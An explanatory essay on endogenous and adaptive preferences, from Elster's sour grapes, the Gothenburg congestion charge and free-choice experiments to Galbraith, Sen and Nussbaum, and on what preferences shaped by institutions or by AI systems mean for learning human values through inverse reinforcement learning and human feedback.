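# Adaptive and Endogenous Preferences: How Institutions Shape the Desires They Serve, and What This Means for Learning Human Values

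## Preferences and the institutions that shape them

An endogenous preference depends on the institution that people use it to judge, whether that is a law, market, price or machine. The best-known kind is the adaptive preference, where someone comes to want what she can get or stops wanting what she cannot. Economists have studied endogenous preferences since at least the early 1970s, and computer scientists have recently taken them up because engineers now train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on people's choices and opinions. Researchers in both fields worry that if an institution can change what people want, asking people what they want is not an independent check on the institution.

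In January 2013 the Swedish city of Gothenburg began to charge drivers for crossing into or out of its centre. Two months earlier, researchers had asked a random sample of residents by post how they would vote in a referendum on the charge and the building projects it would pay for. Leaving out the undecided, 33% were in favour. When the researchers asked a fresh sample the same question in November 2013, 50% were in favour. *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (Hess and Börjesson, 2017) reports both figures, and also that residents' answers on broader matters such as taxes and the environment barely changed between the two surveys.

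If the city had promised to do whatever its residents wanted, it would have dropped the charge in 2012, but a year later it would have faced an even split. Such a promise leaves open which year's opinion should decide.

The later opinion is a good guide if living with the charge taught residents something about it. But if they would have come to accept whatever the city had put in place, their approval is evidence of little more than that the charge exists. The opinion of 2012 is not obviously neutral either, because the people who held it were used to entering the city centre for free.

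### What people want and what they can get

A preference is a person's ranking of two or more options. Her feasible set is the options she can obtain, given constraints such as her income, the law and available transport. The two are independent in principle, so someone can rank a house by the sea above her flat with no prospect of owning one. In *Endogenous Preferences*, the economist Samuel Bowles (1998) uses "preferences" more broadly, for any attribute of a person, other than her beliefs and capacities, that helps explain what she does. These attributes include her values, habits and addictions, and how she construes a situation. All of them can affect her ranking of options, which is what welfare economics works with.

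Welfare economics needs rankings because it usually starts from a preference-satisfaction view of welfare, which holds that a person is better off the more she gets of what she prefers. The view is appealing because nobody has to decide for her what a good life is, and her choices provide evidence of how well she is doing by her own standards.

*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson 2014) describes the standard economic analysis of road charges, in which each driver weighs the charge she pays against the value of the time she saves and the benefit of whatever the revenue buys. The time saved is usually worth less to the average driver than the charge, but the revenue is more than enough to compensate for the loss. The value of time is what drivers themselves would pay for a shorter journey, so if living with the charge changes that amount, the calculation gives different results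 before and after the charge is introduced.

Economists have mostly avoided this trouble by assuming that preferences are exogenous, meaning that institutions do not change them. Bowles traces the assumption to Thomas Hobbes, who in the seventeenth century asked readers to consider men as if they had sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no dealings with one another. Bowles grants that this fiction greatly simplifies economic theory, but he objects that anyone who relies on it where preferences depend on policy can neither predict a new policy's effects accurately nor evaluate them coherently.

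Bad prediction looks like the easier of these two failures to repair. A forecaster who discovers how tolls change tastes can add that effect to her model. The same discovery would help an evaluator predict what will happen, but she would still not know whose tastes to use when judging it.

### Options, beliefs, preferences and behaviour

When an institution changes, people's options, their beliefs about those options, their preferences among them, and their behaviour may all change too. Observers mostly see the behaviour, which is a joint product of the other three. Bowles explains taking an aspirin, for example, by his aversion to pain and his belief that the small white object is an aspirin and will help. If he were convinced that it was chalk, he would leave it in the packet, even though he disliked pain as much as before.

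Suppose a commuter ranks driving for free above taking the bus, and taking the bus above paying a toll to drive. When the city introduces a toll, she can no longer drive for free, so she takes the bus. Her behaviour changes because her options have changed, but her ranking stays the same.

Suppose that over the winter she grows so fond of the bus that she would prefer it even to driving toll-free. This time only her preference has changed. Her options and her beliefs about fares and journey times are the same, and she still catches the same bus every morning. The city couldn't detect the change by counting passengers. It would have to lift the toll and see whether she stayed on the bus, because with her old preference she would go back to driving. Bowles similarly distinguishes a preference from a mere response to incentives by requiring that a preference explain what people do outside the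 setting in which they acquired it.

Lifting the toll is still not a perfect test, because the commuter's beliefs may have changed rather than her tastes. Perhaps she had always thought the bus took fifty minutes, and the toll led her to try it and learn that it takes thirty. She would then stay on the bus after the toll was lifted, even though she had always preferred a thirty-minute bus ride to a toll-free drive. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher has to measure beliefs as well as behaviour, and even then the line between beliefs and tastes can be unclear. Bowles remarks, for example, that his enjoyment of ice cream may depend on his believing that it does not make him fat.

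If people in Gothenburg changed their opinion because they corrected false beliefs, that is a fairly uncontroversial reason to trust the later opinion over the earlier one. A change in tastes alone is not obviously a reason to trust either.

### A measuring rod that moves

In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2005) describes preferences as the measuring rod of economic welfare. The central difficulty is that if preferences are endogenous, the rod changes with the system it measures.

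To make this exact, let *x* be a city with free roads and *y* the same city with a road charge. Write *q*(*x*) for the tastes people have after living in *x* long enough for their tastes to settle, and *q*(*y*) for the equivalent in *y*. Von Weizsäcker assumes that living in a state of affairs raises people's valuation of it relative to the alternatives. So if people with tastes *q*(*y*) prefer free roads even though they live with the charge, then people with tastes *q*(*x*) prefer free roads too. He calls such preferences "adaptive", but the philosopher Jon Elster uses that word for something narrower, so "status-quo-favouring" is a less confusing name.

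If we set ties aside, his assumption allows three patterns. People might prefer free roads whichever city formed their tastes, or they might prefer the charge whichever city formed them. In either of these cases preferences may well shift in strength, but nothing much hangs on it, because both sets of tastes deliver the same verdict. An evaluator can use whichever she likes. (The assumption excludes the case in which people always prefer the city they do not live in.)

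In the remaining pattern, the awkward one, the same people prefer *x* when they have tastes *q*(*x*) and *y* when they have tastes *q*(*y*), so each arrangement is better by the standard it produces. Some Gothenburg residents may have been in this position, but the surveys used two separate samples, so they cannot show that any particular person was.

On von Weizsäcker's account, we cannot break the tie by asking in which city people are better satisfied. A utility function here only expresses a ranking in numbers, and numbers that come from different tastes have no common unit, so a score of seven under *q*(*x*) cannot be compared with a score of five under *q*(*y*). He concludes that a timeless comparison between the two states is not really feasible. His own solution is to follow a person through a series of changes and ask whether each is an improvement when it happens.

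### How machines learn what people want

Value learning means inferring what people want or value from their choices, ratings or words, so that an AI system can act on it. The alternative is to write the values down by hand, but *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) calls such representations notoriously difficult to engineer. The system usually learns a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome or action. Engineers then train the system to maximize the expected total of these numbers.

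Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the behaviour that scores best. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper on the method, defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The learner has a record of what someone did in each situation and a model of where each available action would have led. It assumes that she acted well by her own standards and looks for a reward function that ranks her actions highest.

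There are always many rules that fit a record of behaviour. A rule that gives every outcome the same number makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any record. Researchers therefore add criteria to choose among the candidates, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain, but these criteria add no evidence about the person. While the toll stands, for example, the bus-riding commuter's old and new rankings both make the bus her best option. A learner that observes her every morning for a year, and accounts correctly for the cost of the toll, still cannot tell which ranking she has.

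The other main approach asks people directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is arguably the most common method of aligning AI systems with what people want, according to Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. In a typical version, a person sees two answers from the system and picks the better one. Engineers collect many such comparisons and fit a reward model to them, commonly on the assumption that the probability of choosing *A* over *B* is

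1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))),

where *r* is the reward. Equal rewards predict an even split, and a lead of one point for *A* predicts that people will choose it about 73% of the time. The engineers then train the system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Asking people for their preferences solves part of the problem with the commuter, since she can be asked about a free drive she is in no position to take, but it does not solve the problem with Gothenburg. A reward model fitted to answers from November 2012 would score the city without the charge clearly higher, while one fitted to answers from a year later would score the city about equally with and without it. If engineers pooled the same number of answers from each year, the model would estimate support for the charge at about 42%, which matches opinion in neither year. The fitting procedure cannot determine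 which of these results is right, because it treats every comparison as a measurement of one fixed quantity.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, find the same assumption across existing alignment methods. They illustrate the difficulty with Alice, a user with health problems who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order something like a burger. An assistant that optimises a single reward function has to take that function from some version of Alice, and better data about either version would not settle which one it should obey.

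Existing institutions have already shaped the preferences in an AI system's training data, much as free roads may have shaped opinions in 2012. The system can also change preferences itself, like the road charge. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that most work on alignment treats preferences as fixed targets external to the system, when the system helps shape what people attend to and come to want. Even asking for feedback may have some effect, since, as they point out, people express different preferences when they choose between options than when they rate or price them.

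Engineers could collect fresh feedback and retrain, which would help when a reward model is out of date. But if the system has changed its users' preferences, the retrained model would learn the changed preferences, and satisfying them would count as success.

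## How people come to want what they can get

Elster explained his narrower sense of "adaptive" with a fable told by both Aesop and La Fontaine. A hungry fox sees ripe grapes on a high vine. He can't reach them, so he says they are sour.

Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, uses the fable of the fox and the grapes to challenge utilitarians who judge arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so Elster finds it hard to justify withholding the grapes by appealing to that preference. Whether such a preference should count for less is a separate question from how it forms.

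### What happens to the fox

The fox is hungry and wants the grapes, but then he discovers that he can't reach them. Wanting something you know you can't have is unpleasant. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes adaptation, on Elster's account, as a reaction to this pain of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs, desires or actions conflict.

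Eating the grapes would end the fox's discomfort, but the vine is too high, so he stops wanting them instead. He neither decides to stop nor notices the change. In his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Richard Holton calls this a blind causal mechanism, or in Elster's terms a drive. Afterwards the fox prefers walking on to eating the grapes, and if anyone asks why, the reasons he gives are about the grapes rather than the height of the vine.

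An adaptive preference in Elster's sense is therefore one that has moved towards what a person can get because they can get it, through a process they did not choose. Whether a preference is adaptive depends on its cause rather than its content. A second fox who ate from the same vine yesterday and found the grapes disgusting would also rank walking on above eating them, and would give the same reason, but only the first fox has an adaptive preference. A researcher who asked both foxes to rank their options would get identical answers, so she would need to know their histories to tell them apart.

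An adaptive preference also has to be caused by the feasible set, and Elster's own examples don't always meet this condition. He describes a man who longs for Paris when he is in London and for London when he is in Paris, and calls his preferences "counteradaptive", the reverse of the fox's. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, objects that the man can leave either city whenever he likes, so moving changes his location but not his options. A better opposite to the fox is someone who wants the grass on the other side of a fence because the fence keeps him out.

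Mongin's point also separates Elster's adaptive preferences from von Weizsäcker's status-quo-favouring ones. A tenant who could move at any time but grows fond of her flat by living in it has a status-quo-favouring preference. If she stops wanting a house by the sea because she will never be able to afford one, her preference is adaptive. Both processes could have occurred in Gothenburg, where the charge changed what residents lived with and also took free driving away from them.

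Elster also has to assume that people can rank things they can't have. This causes no problem for the fox in the fable, who knows what grapes are. But Elster applies his account to the Industrial Revolution too, and Mongin objects that this means assuming people who lived before it could rank industrial societies they had no way to imagine.

### Changes that resemble adaptation

The fable is a slightly awkward illustration of its moral. As Holton points out, the fox is wrong to think the grapes are sour, but he could have stopped wanting them without making any mistake. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, reserves the name "sour grapes" for the mistaken belief, which he thinks is irrational because the fox's reasons for forming it are unrelated to its truth. We could find out which change has occurred by letting the fox taste a grape. If only his belief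 has changed, he will want the bunch again, but if he has lost the desire, he can agree that the grape is sweet and still not want another.

People also change how they rank their options by trying them. Suppose a violinist fails to get into an orchestra, joins a string quartet to keep in practice, and after a year likes quartets better, so much that she would turn down a place in the orchestra. The rejection led her to try the quartet, but her ranking changed because of what she discovered by playing in it.

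Elster separates adaptive preferences from those formed by learning or habit roughly by whether they reverse when the lost option returns. An adaptive preference depends on the option being out of reach, so the desire should return when the option does. The fox in the fable would eat the grapes if the vine sagged within reach. Elster classes learning and habit as irreversible changes, so the new preference should survive when the old option comes back.

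The test is less helpful for telling habit from learning. Mongin discusses Elster's example of a farmer who has worked in the city and returns, nostalgic, to the countryside. He may have learned from the comparison that farming suits him, or he may just be unable to give up the way of life he grew up with. Either way, he stays on the farm when he could go back to the city. Addiction is easier to tell from adaptation, because a smoker on a long flight still wants a cigarette even though she can't have one. If her preference were adaptive, the craving would fade because smoking was impossible.

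A desire that seems to return may never have gone away. Breakey describes people who work up scorn for a lover or a promotion they can't have and dwell on its defects, but still want it. When the promotion comes through, they admit that they wanted it all along. He also describes resignation, in which someone learns from repeated failure that nothing she does will help. She stops applying for promotions but would still like one. In both cases, an observer who offers the promotion will see the same thing as if the desire had gone and come back. The observer may also miss real cases of adaptation, since a person who gave something up the way the fox did may, thirty years later, be indifferent to it out of habit.

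Manipulation differs from adaptation in what causes preferences to change. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) takes an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience comes out wanting ice cream. Ice cream was available all along, so nobody has adapted to a constraint. If the cinema instead ran out of popcorn and flashed images that put people off it, the audience's preferences would move towards what is attainable, but this would still be manipulation. The shortage would explain why the manager showed the images, and the images would explain the change in the audience's tastes. In adaptation, the constraint itself changes what someone wants, as when the fox stops wanting the grapes he can't reach.

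People can also get used to a condition without changing their minds about it. Suppose a man moves from a bright flat to a dark one and rates his satisfaction with life at eight out of ten before the move, five just after it and eight again a year later. If he would still swap back tomorrow, his ranking of the two flats hasn't changed. Breakey excludes such cases because they involve a change in felt satisfaction, not in preference. LibreTexts notes that people who have adapted may report more wellbeing than their circumstances warrant, but reported wellbeing can recover whether or not preferences have adapted, so the man's return to eight doesn't show that he no longer minds the dark.

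### Adapting on purpose

Elster does not object when people deliberately adjust their desires to what they can get, as Stoics and Buddhists try to do. He calls this character planning. In precommitment, a person instead changes her options and leaves her desires alone, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't go to the sirens.

He notes that adaptation, unlike character planning, tends to overshoot. The fox comes to despise grapes when he only needed to stop pining for them, while a planner can stop once her wants match what she can get. Adaptation also tends to make people value unavailable options less, while planning tends to make them value available options more. Mongin observes that this second difference is hard to express in ordinary utility theory, where utility has no absolute zero. If the fox used to prefer grapes to berries and now prefers berries,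 his ranking is the same whether he came to value grapes less or berries more.

Colburn treats these as descriptions and looks for the distinction itself. He finds several versions of it in Elster and thinks that none is adequate as it stands. Elster at one point calls adaptation "purely causal", but the character planning that Stoics practise is causal too. Elster also stresses that adaptation is unconscious, but people rarely decide to become hungry or sleepy either, and no plausible view of autonomy would treat the resulting desires as a problem.

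Elster also suggests that drives shape adaptive preferences, while meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have, shape planned ones. Colburn objects with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A wife who was brought up to be obedient hates washing the dishes, but she also wants to have only obedient desires, so she unconsciously suppresses the hatred. A meta-preference has shaped her preference, yet this looks nothing like character planning, particularly if she wants to be obedient because her society offers so little to women who aren't. Colburn also argues that a drive can shape a planned preference, as when someone who is constantly hungry deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat as much as possible.

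Colburn's own answer is that adaptation involves covert influence. In his sense, an influence is covert when it can explain a preference only while the person is unaware of it, so merely going unnoticed isn't enough. The cinema's advertisements meet this condition. Once someone in the audience learns about them, she may find her own reasons for wanting ice cream, or she may regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the advertisements alone don't explain a preference she sincerely holds.

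He connects this to autonomy, which he takes to be deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. When an influence is covert, the reasons a person gives for wanting something play no part in why she wants it, so it is hard to say that she decided. The fox is a good example, because if he realised that he calls the grapes sour only because he can't reach them, he could hardly go on believing it on that basis.

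A person can also adapt knowingly. Suppose a pianist injures her hand and will never perform again. She resolves to care less about performing, gives away her concert recordings and takes up teaching, and two years later she would rather teach. She knew throughout why she was changing, and the change happened anyway, so nothing covert explains her new preference. Colburn counts this as character planning and allows, rightly it seems, that it can support her autonomy if, on reflection, she would endorse the kind of person she is trying to become.

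In a harder version of the case, the pianist makes no resolution. She notices that she has stopped longing for the stage, understands that this is because it is closed to her, and still doesn't long for it again. On Elster's definition her preference is adaptive, because it moved towards the attainable by a process she didn't choose. But the influence isn't covert, since it continues after she discovers it. Colburn holds that adaptation is always covert, so he would have to say that this isn't adaptation, and it isn't planning either.

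Colburn's argument that the fox must be unaware relies on the fox in the fable having a belief about the grapes, and a belief is hard to keep once you see that you have no evidence for it. But someone whose desire has merely faded need not hold any belief that could turn out to be unfounded. So his account is more convincing for people who deceive themselves about what they are missing than for people who just stop wanting it.

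Many people are somewhere between the two pianists. Breakey uses the term "Hellenistic adaptation", after the Stoics and Epicureans, for giving up a desire because holding it does not make one happy. On his account, the process can range from a strict regimen to a largely unconscious drift. Someone who burns old photographs and tells himself to get over a former lover is partly changing the desire himself, and Breakey sees no reason why that shouldn't begin to count as autonomous. People can also plan openly to use a mechanism they don't control. Mongin discusses a soldier who asks to go to the front, perhaps in the hope that combat will make him braver. If it does, he will have chosen to let his circumstances change him without choosing each change as it happens.

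### Does choosing change liking?

Psychologists have spent decades on an experiment that bears on the fox's third and fourth steps, from discomfort to a lower opinion of what one has to do without. In the free-choice design, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate or rank a set of items, choose between two of them, and then rate or rank the whole set again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected item to fall, a pattern called spreading. Psychologists usually explained it by dissonance, saying that the rejected item's good qualities conflict with the decision to reject it, so the chooser comes to like it less. Unlike the fox, though, the chooser could have had the item she turned down.

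In 2010 Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that the design would produce spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose, for example, that Ann's true liking is 7 out of 10 for one poster and 5 for another, and that neither ever changes. Each time she rates a poster, her rating is either one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. The experimenter wants to give her a difficult choice, so he picks two posters that she has rated equally. She can only have rated these two equally if she gave both a 6, which underrates the one she prefers and overrates the other. She chooses the one she prefers. When she rates the posters again, her ratings will average 7 and 5. On average, the chosen poster gains a point and the rejected poster loses one, so the experimenter records two points of spreading even though Ann's preferences haven't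 changed.

The experimenter could tell from Ann's choice which of her first ratings was too low, and so which poster to expect to rise. Adding a control group that rated twice and never chose did not solve the problem, because researchers typically dropped the roughly 25% of choosers who picked the item they had rated lower but kept everyone in the control group, including the people who would have done the same.

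Chen and Risen found the same mistake in a 2007 experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom with four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. Suppose a child who seems to like an apple, a banana and a cherry equally chooses the apple over the banana, and then chooses between the banana and the cherry. The experimenters expected an even split in the second choice if the first had no effect. But only three of the six possible rankings of the fruits put the apple above the banana (apple-banana-cherry, apple-cherry-banana and cherry-apple-banana). The cherry ranks above the banana in two of those three, so if preferences are fixed, only about a third of children should choose the fruit they had rejected. In the experiment, 37% of the children chose the rejected option, which the experimenters had read as evidence that rejecting something made children like it less.

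To measure the artefact directly, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank fifteen art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half the students chose between the two rankings, and the other half chose after the second, so their choice could not have caused any change in ranking. The chosen and rejected prints still spread apart by 1.75 places in the group that chose last, against 2.20 in the group that chose first, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a second study, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The spread was 0.94 places in the group that chose last and 1.94 in the group that chose first. About half the spread in this study therefore appeared without any prior choice, and the evidence that choosing caused the rest fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

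Chen and Risen also offered a general proof that the artefact must appear whenever their assumptions hold. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found the proof mathematically incorrect as stated, though partly recoverable. This weakens Chen and Risen's claim, but the old experiments are still unreliable, because students showed spreading even before they had chosen. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, also produced spreading in computer simulations that held every preference fixed.

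Later researchers designed experiments in which choices could not reveal existing tastes. In one that Izuma and Murayama review, Tali Sharot and colleagues told people they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds. The screen showed only nonsense strings, so the choices could not reflect anyone's preferences, but people came to like the destinations they believed they had chosen. Johansson et al. (2013) used choice blindness, in which experimenters mislead people about which option they picked. When participants were led to believe they had chosen a face they had rejected, they later found it more attractive and chose it more often. This is particularly good evidence because a real rejection suggests lower liking, so the artefact would have lowered the ratings. However, *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports an experiment that had people compare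 the items explicitly and found no effect of choosing.

Researchers express the size of the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. An earlier meta-analysis of mostly uncorrected experiments estimated it at 0.61. Izuma and Murayama pooled the four suitable corrected studies they could find and got 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and got 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49 and no evidence of publication bias. The effect therefore remains after correction, but it is about a third smaller than the earlier estimate of 0.61. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.40 means that the average person who has chosen shows more spreading than about 66% of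 people who have not.

It is less clear that people's preferences change without their noticing, as the fox's do. Some of the evidence for this came from patients with amnesia, who showed spreading although they could not remember what they had chosen. Izuma and Murayama point out that the artefact could produce the same result, since it also appears in people who have not yet made a choice and so have no memory of one.

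Sharot and colleagues also included a condition in which a computer picked the destination at random, and found no change in liking. The fox is closer to that condition than to the free choosers, because he never decided to go without grapes. One null result isn't conclusive, but there is much better laboratory evidence that people come to favor what they chose than that they come to dislike what someone else has put out of reach.

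## Whether a preference counts for less because of how it was formed

Suppose a farmer offers to lower the vine for the fox, who no longer wants the grapes at all and tells her not to bother. If she cares only about giving him what he wants, she should leave the vine alone, even though its height is the only reason he doesn't want the grapes.

### Elster's argument against utilitarianism

Elster turns the fox's case into an argument against utilitarianism in an essay for *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). It has three premises:

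1. Utilitarians judge an arrangement solely by how well it satisfies the wants that people have.
2. An arrangement can cause people to want only what it lets them have.
3. Satisfying wants that it caused in this way does not justify an arrangement.

A utilitarian can reject the first premise by counting only informed preferences, the ones people hold after trying the alternatives. Elster agrees that such preferences deserve more weight, as long as they belong to the people concerned and not to some superior body. But trying the alternatives doesn't always give a person a single preference for the utilitarian to count. A labourer who has lived in both the city and the countryside might prefer whichever one he is living in at the time.

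Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution. Let *x* be pre-industrial Britain, *y* industrial Britain, and *z* a Britain in which more people share the benefits of industry. People with pre-industrial tastes like *x* best. Industrialisation makes them want more, so they come to rank *z* above *y* and *y* above *x*, but they can't have *z* and they are frustrated. These invented scores fit his description:

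| | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes formed in *x* | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Tastes formed in *y* | 2 | 6 | 12 |

An ordinal utilitarian uses only the order of the scores in each row. The order of *x* and *y* differs between rows, so she can't recommend either. A cardinal utilitarian also compares the size of the scores across rows. People living in *x* with pre-industrial tastes score 10 and people living in *y* with industrial tastes score 6, so she has to call the move from *x* to *y* a mistake.

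Elster finds this unacceptable. Industrialisation released people from adaptive preferences, and he doesn't believe that the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy. If welfare were all that mattered, he suggests, we could solve social problems with vast doses of tranquillisers.

The fox is an easier case for the cardinal utilitarian. If the fox would enjoy the grapes more than he now enjoys going without them, she can tell the farmer to lower the vine. So she can accept Holton's remark in his preface to *Sour grapes* that the fox would have done better with the grapes. She has to disagree with Elster only when people recover a desire and then can't satisfy it.

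Elster admits to a gap in his argument even there. Sociologists who studied American soldiers found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. Robert Merton later suggested that frequent promotions had given soldiers excessive hopes. If industrial workers were frustrated for the same reason, a utilitarian could disregard their frustration because it came from mistaken beliefs, and might then rank *y* above *x* without appealing to autonomy. Elster answers that even someone who correctly thinks she has a modest chance of getting ahead may be acutely dissatisfied. This is plausible, but he doesn't show how much of the workers' frustration arose without mistaken beliefs, and he says he is not fully confident in this reply.

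The third premise depends on a notion of autonomy that Elster doesn't define. He can list many processes that produce non-autonomous wants, but he won't say that all other wants are autonomous. He tentatively proposes that a change in what someone can get may leave her indifferent between two options but should never reverse a strict preference. The fox fails this test because he used to prefer eating the grapes to walking on and now prefers walking on. The violinist who came to prefer quartets after an orchestra turned her down also fails it, even though she changed her mind by learning what quartets are like.

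Elster also has a test that is easier to apply to particular people. If someone wants to do something, is free to do it, and knows she is free not to, then necessity hasn't shaped her desire.

### Galbraith and Hayek on manufactured wants

The fox's circumstances make him want less, but institutions can also make people want more. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought that producers in rich countries do this all the time. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), he argues against the idea that people's wants stay just as urgent however much they already have.

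Galbraith starts from the premise that production creates many of the wants it satisfies. He adds that a want can't be urgent if someone else has to contrive it, least of all the producer who satisfies it. He concludes that "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants."

Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith* points out that Galbraith saw an admirable case for satisfying even wants with bizarre or immoral origins, so his complaint wasn't that the wants are silly. He imagines a man whom demons assail every morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the demons simply turn up, we should applaud his efforts to find the goods. But if he cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stir them up, he might do better with fewer demons.

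Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He granted that most wants don't arise spontaneously, but denied that this makes them unimportant. In a passage quoted in the Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect*, he argued that anyone who dismisses desires because they aren't innate must also dismiss the whole cultural achievement of man. For example, nobody would want novels if nobody had ever written one, but that isn't an argument against literature.

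Hayek is right that a want can matter without being original, but the man with the demons may be no better off after satisfying his wants than he was before he had them. Suppose an advertisement makes a woman ashamed of her phone, and she buys a new one to get rid of the shame. The manufacturer has removed a discomfort that it caused, so the relief isn't a net benefit. A girl who reads her first novel and wants another also has a want that production created, but she has gained a pleasure she didn't have before.

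To tell these two cases apart, we have to compare how well off each person was before she had the want with how well off she is after satisfying it. Galbraith concedes that such comparisons "rest on technically vulnerable ground". An economist who works only with rankings can't make these comparisons, so she can't use his argument or show that it fails.

Producers can also create demand without changing anyone's preferences. The Independent Institute sets Galbraith's claim beside a remark by Steve Jobs of Apple that people often don't know what they want until you show it to them. Someone who has always liked reading in bed may discover that a tablet is good for it, in which case Apple has changed her beliefs about how to get what she already wanted.

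Even where Galbraith is right, his argument is stronger against creating wants than against satisfying them. Elster imagines people in an industrial society saying that they were happier before they got their fancy new things but would be miserable without them now. Closing the factories would not make these people as content as they were before unless they also lost their new wants.

### Sen, Nussbaum and the capability approach

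The economist Amartya Sen argues that people who have long been poor may learn to want little. In a passage that LibreTexts quotes, he says that someone who is ill-fed, unsheltered and ill can still rank high in happiness or desire-fulfilment if she has learned to take pleasure in small mercies. If she rated her life at eight out of ten and a richer neighbour with expensive tastes rated his at five, a government that measured need by satisfaction would help the neighbour first. Sen concludes that satisfaction is the wrong measure of how well people are doing.

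The philosopher Martha Nussbaum is more willing to find fault with the preferences themselves. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. One of her examples is Vasanti, an Indian woman who put up with her husband's abuse. Nussbaum writes that, at the time, Vasanti didn't think of herself as having rights that her husband was violating. Nussbaum thinks a preference to put up with abuse should not have the same role in policy as a preference to protect one's own body.

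A utilitarian might compromise by saying that something has value only if someone desires it, but that a stronger desire doesn't make it more valuable. Sen and Williams object, in the introduction to their collection, that a woman's freedom could then be extremely valuable while she had even the faintest wish for it, and worthless once that wish disappeared. Adaptation would do no damage until it removed the last trace of desire, and would then destroy all of the value at once. They suggest that something can be valuable even if nobody desires it, since people under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom.

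Sen and Nussbaum's remedy is the capability approach, which assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well fed, and a capability is a real opportunity to achieve it. A fasting person and a starving person both go without food, but only the fasting person has the capability to be well fed. By this measure, Sen's hungry woman is badly off even if she says she is happy.

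Adaptation can still distort the results. LibreTexts warns that if a group draws up its own list of important capabilities, people with low aspirations may leave off the things they think they will never have. And if assessors look only at opportunities, they can't distinguish a woman who freely turns one down from a woman who believes it isn't for people like her. Nussbaum avoids the problem with group lists by proposing a list of her own, but this invites the charge of paternalism.

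Researchers also disagree about how common adaptation is among deprived people. David Clark, writing about development studies, found that the available evidence gave only limited support to the adaptation argument and was not always easy to interpret. Sen could still be right that satisfaction is a misleading measure in principle, but officials would need better evidence before discounting what a particular group told them.

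### Making the best of bad options

In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) argues that critics of utilitarianism have misunderstood what a preference is. A woman in Vasanti's position may stay with her husband because she would have no home or income if she left. Her choice shows that she prefers staying to destitution, but it doesn't show that she prefers staying to having a safe home of her own. If she would prefer the safe home, a preference-satisfaction view implies that she is badly off because she can't have it. A utilitarian can therefore explain why she needs help without claiming that anything is wrong with her preferences.

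The philosopher Serene Khader objects that bad circumstances can deform people's preferences, and that anyone who treats preference satisfaction as the goal of development would have to satisfy the deformed ones too. Baber answers that people who really have acquired a taste for bad conditions are typically better off getting what they now want. In Baber's view, they are badly off because they can't get alternatives that they, too, would consider more desirable.

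Baber is persuasive about people whose choices merely reflect poor options. The commuter who takes the bus because of the toll is a small-scale example, since her choice doesn't show that she prefers the bus to a toll-free drive. But Baber's account is less convincing if the person has no ranking of the better life, or ranks it lower. If Vasanti had no idea that she had rights, it isn't clear how she would have ranked a life in which she could enforce them. Mongin raised the same difficulty about people who lived before industrialisation. And the fox who has truly lost his desire for the grapes prefers walking on to eating them, so Baber can't say that he is missing something he prefers.

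### Whether adaptation is itself a defect

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many preferences others have dismissed as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing. He holds that people ordinarily have some reason to pursue what they prefer, though other reasons can outweigh it. He also thinks that preferences in general respond to people's past choices, which supports a presumption that adaptive ones are rational too. He would identify the exceptions by asking whether the person endorses the preference when she reflects on it.

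Bruckner accepts that this test needs more work. People can endorse irrational things on reflection, such as circular preferences, but few could meet a test that required them to reflect with full information about every alternative. Oppression can also shape the standards people use when they reflect. The wife in Friedman's example, who wants to have only obedient desires, would presumably endorse her willingness to wash the dishes.

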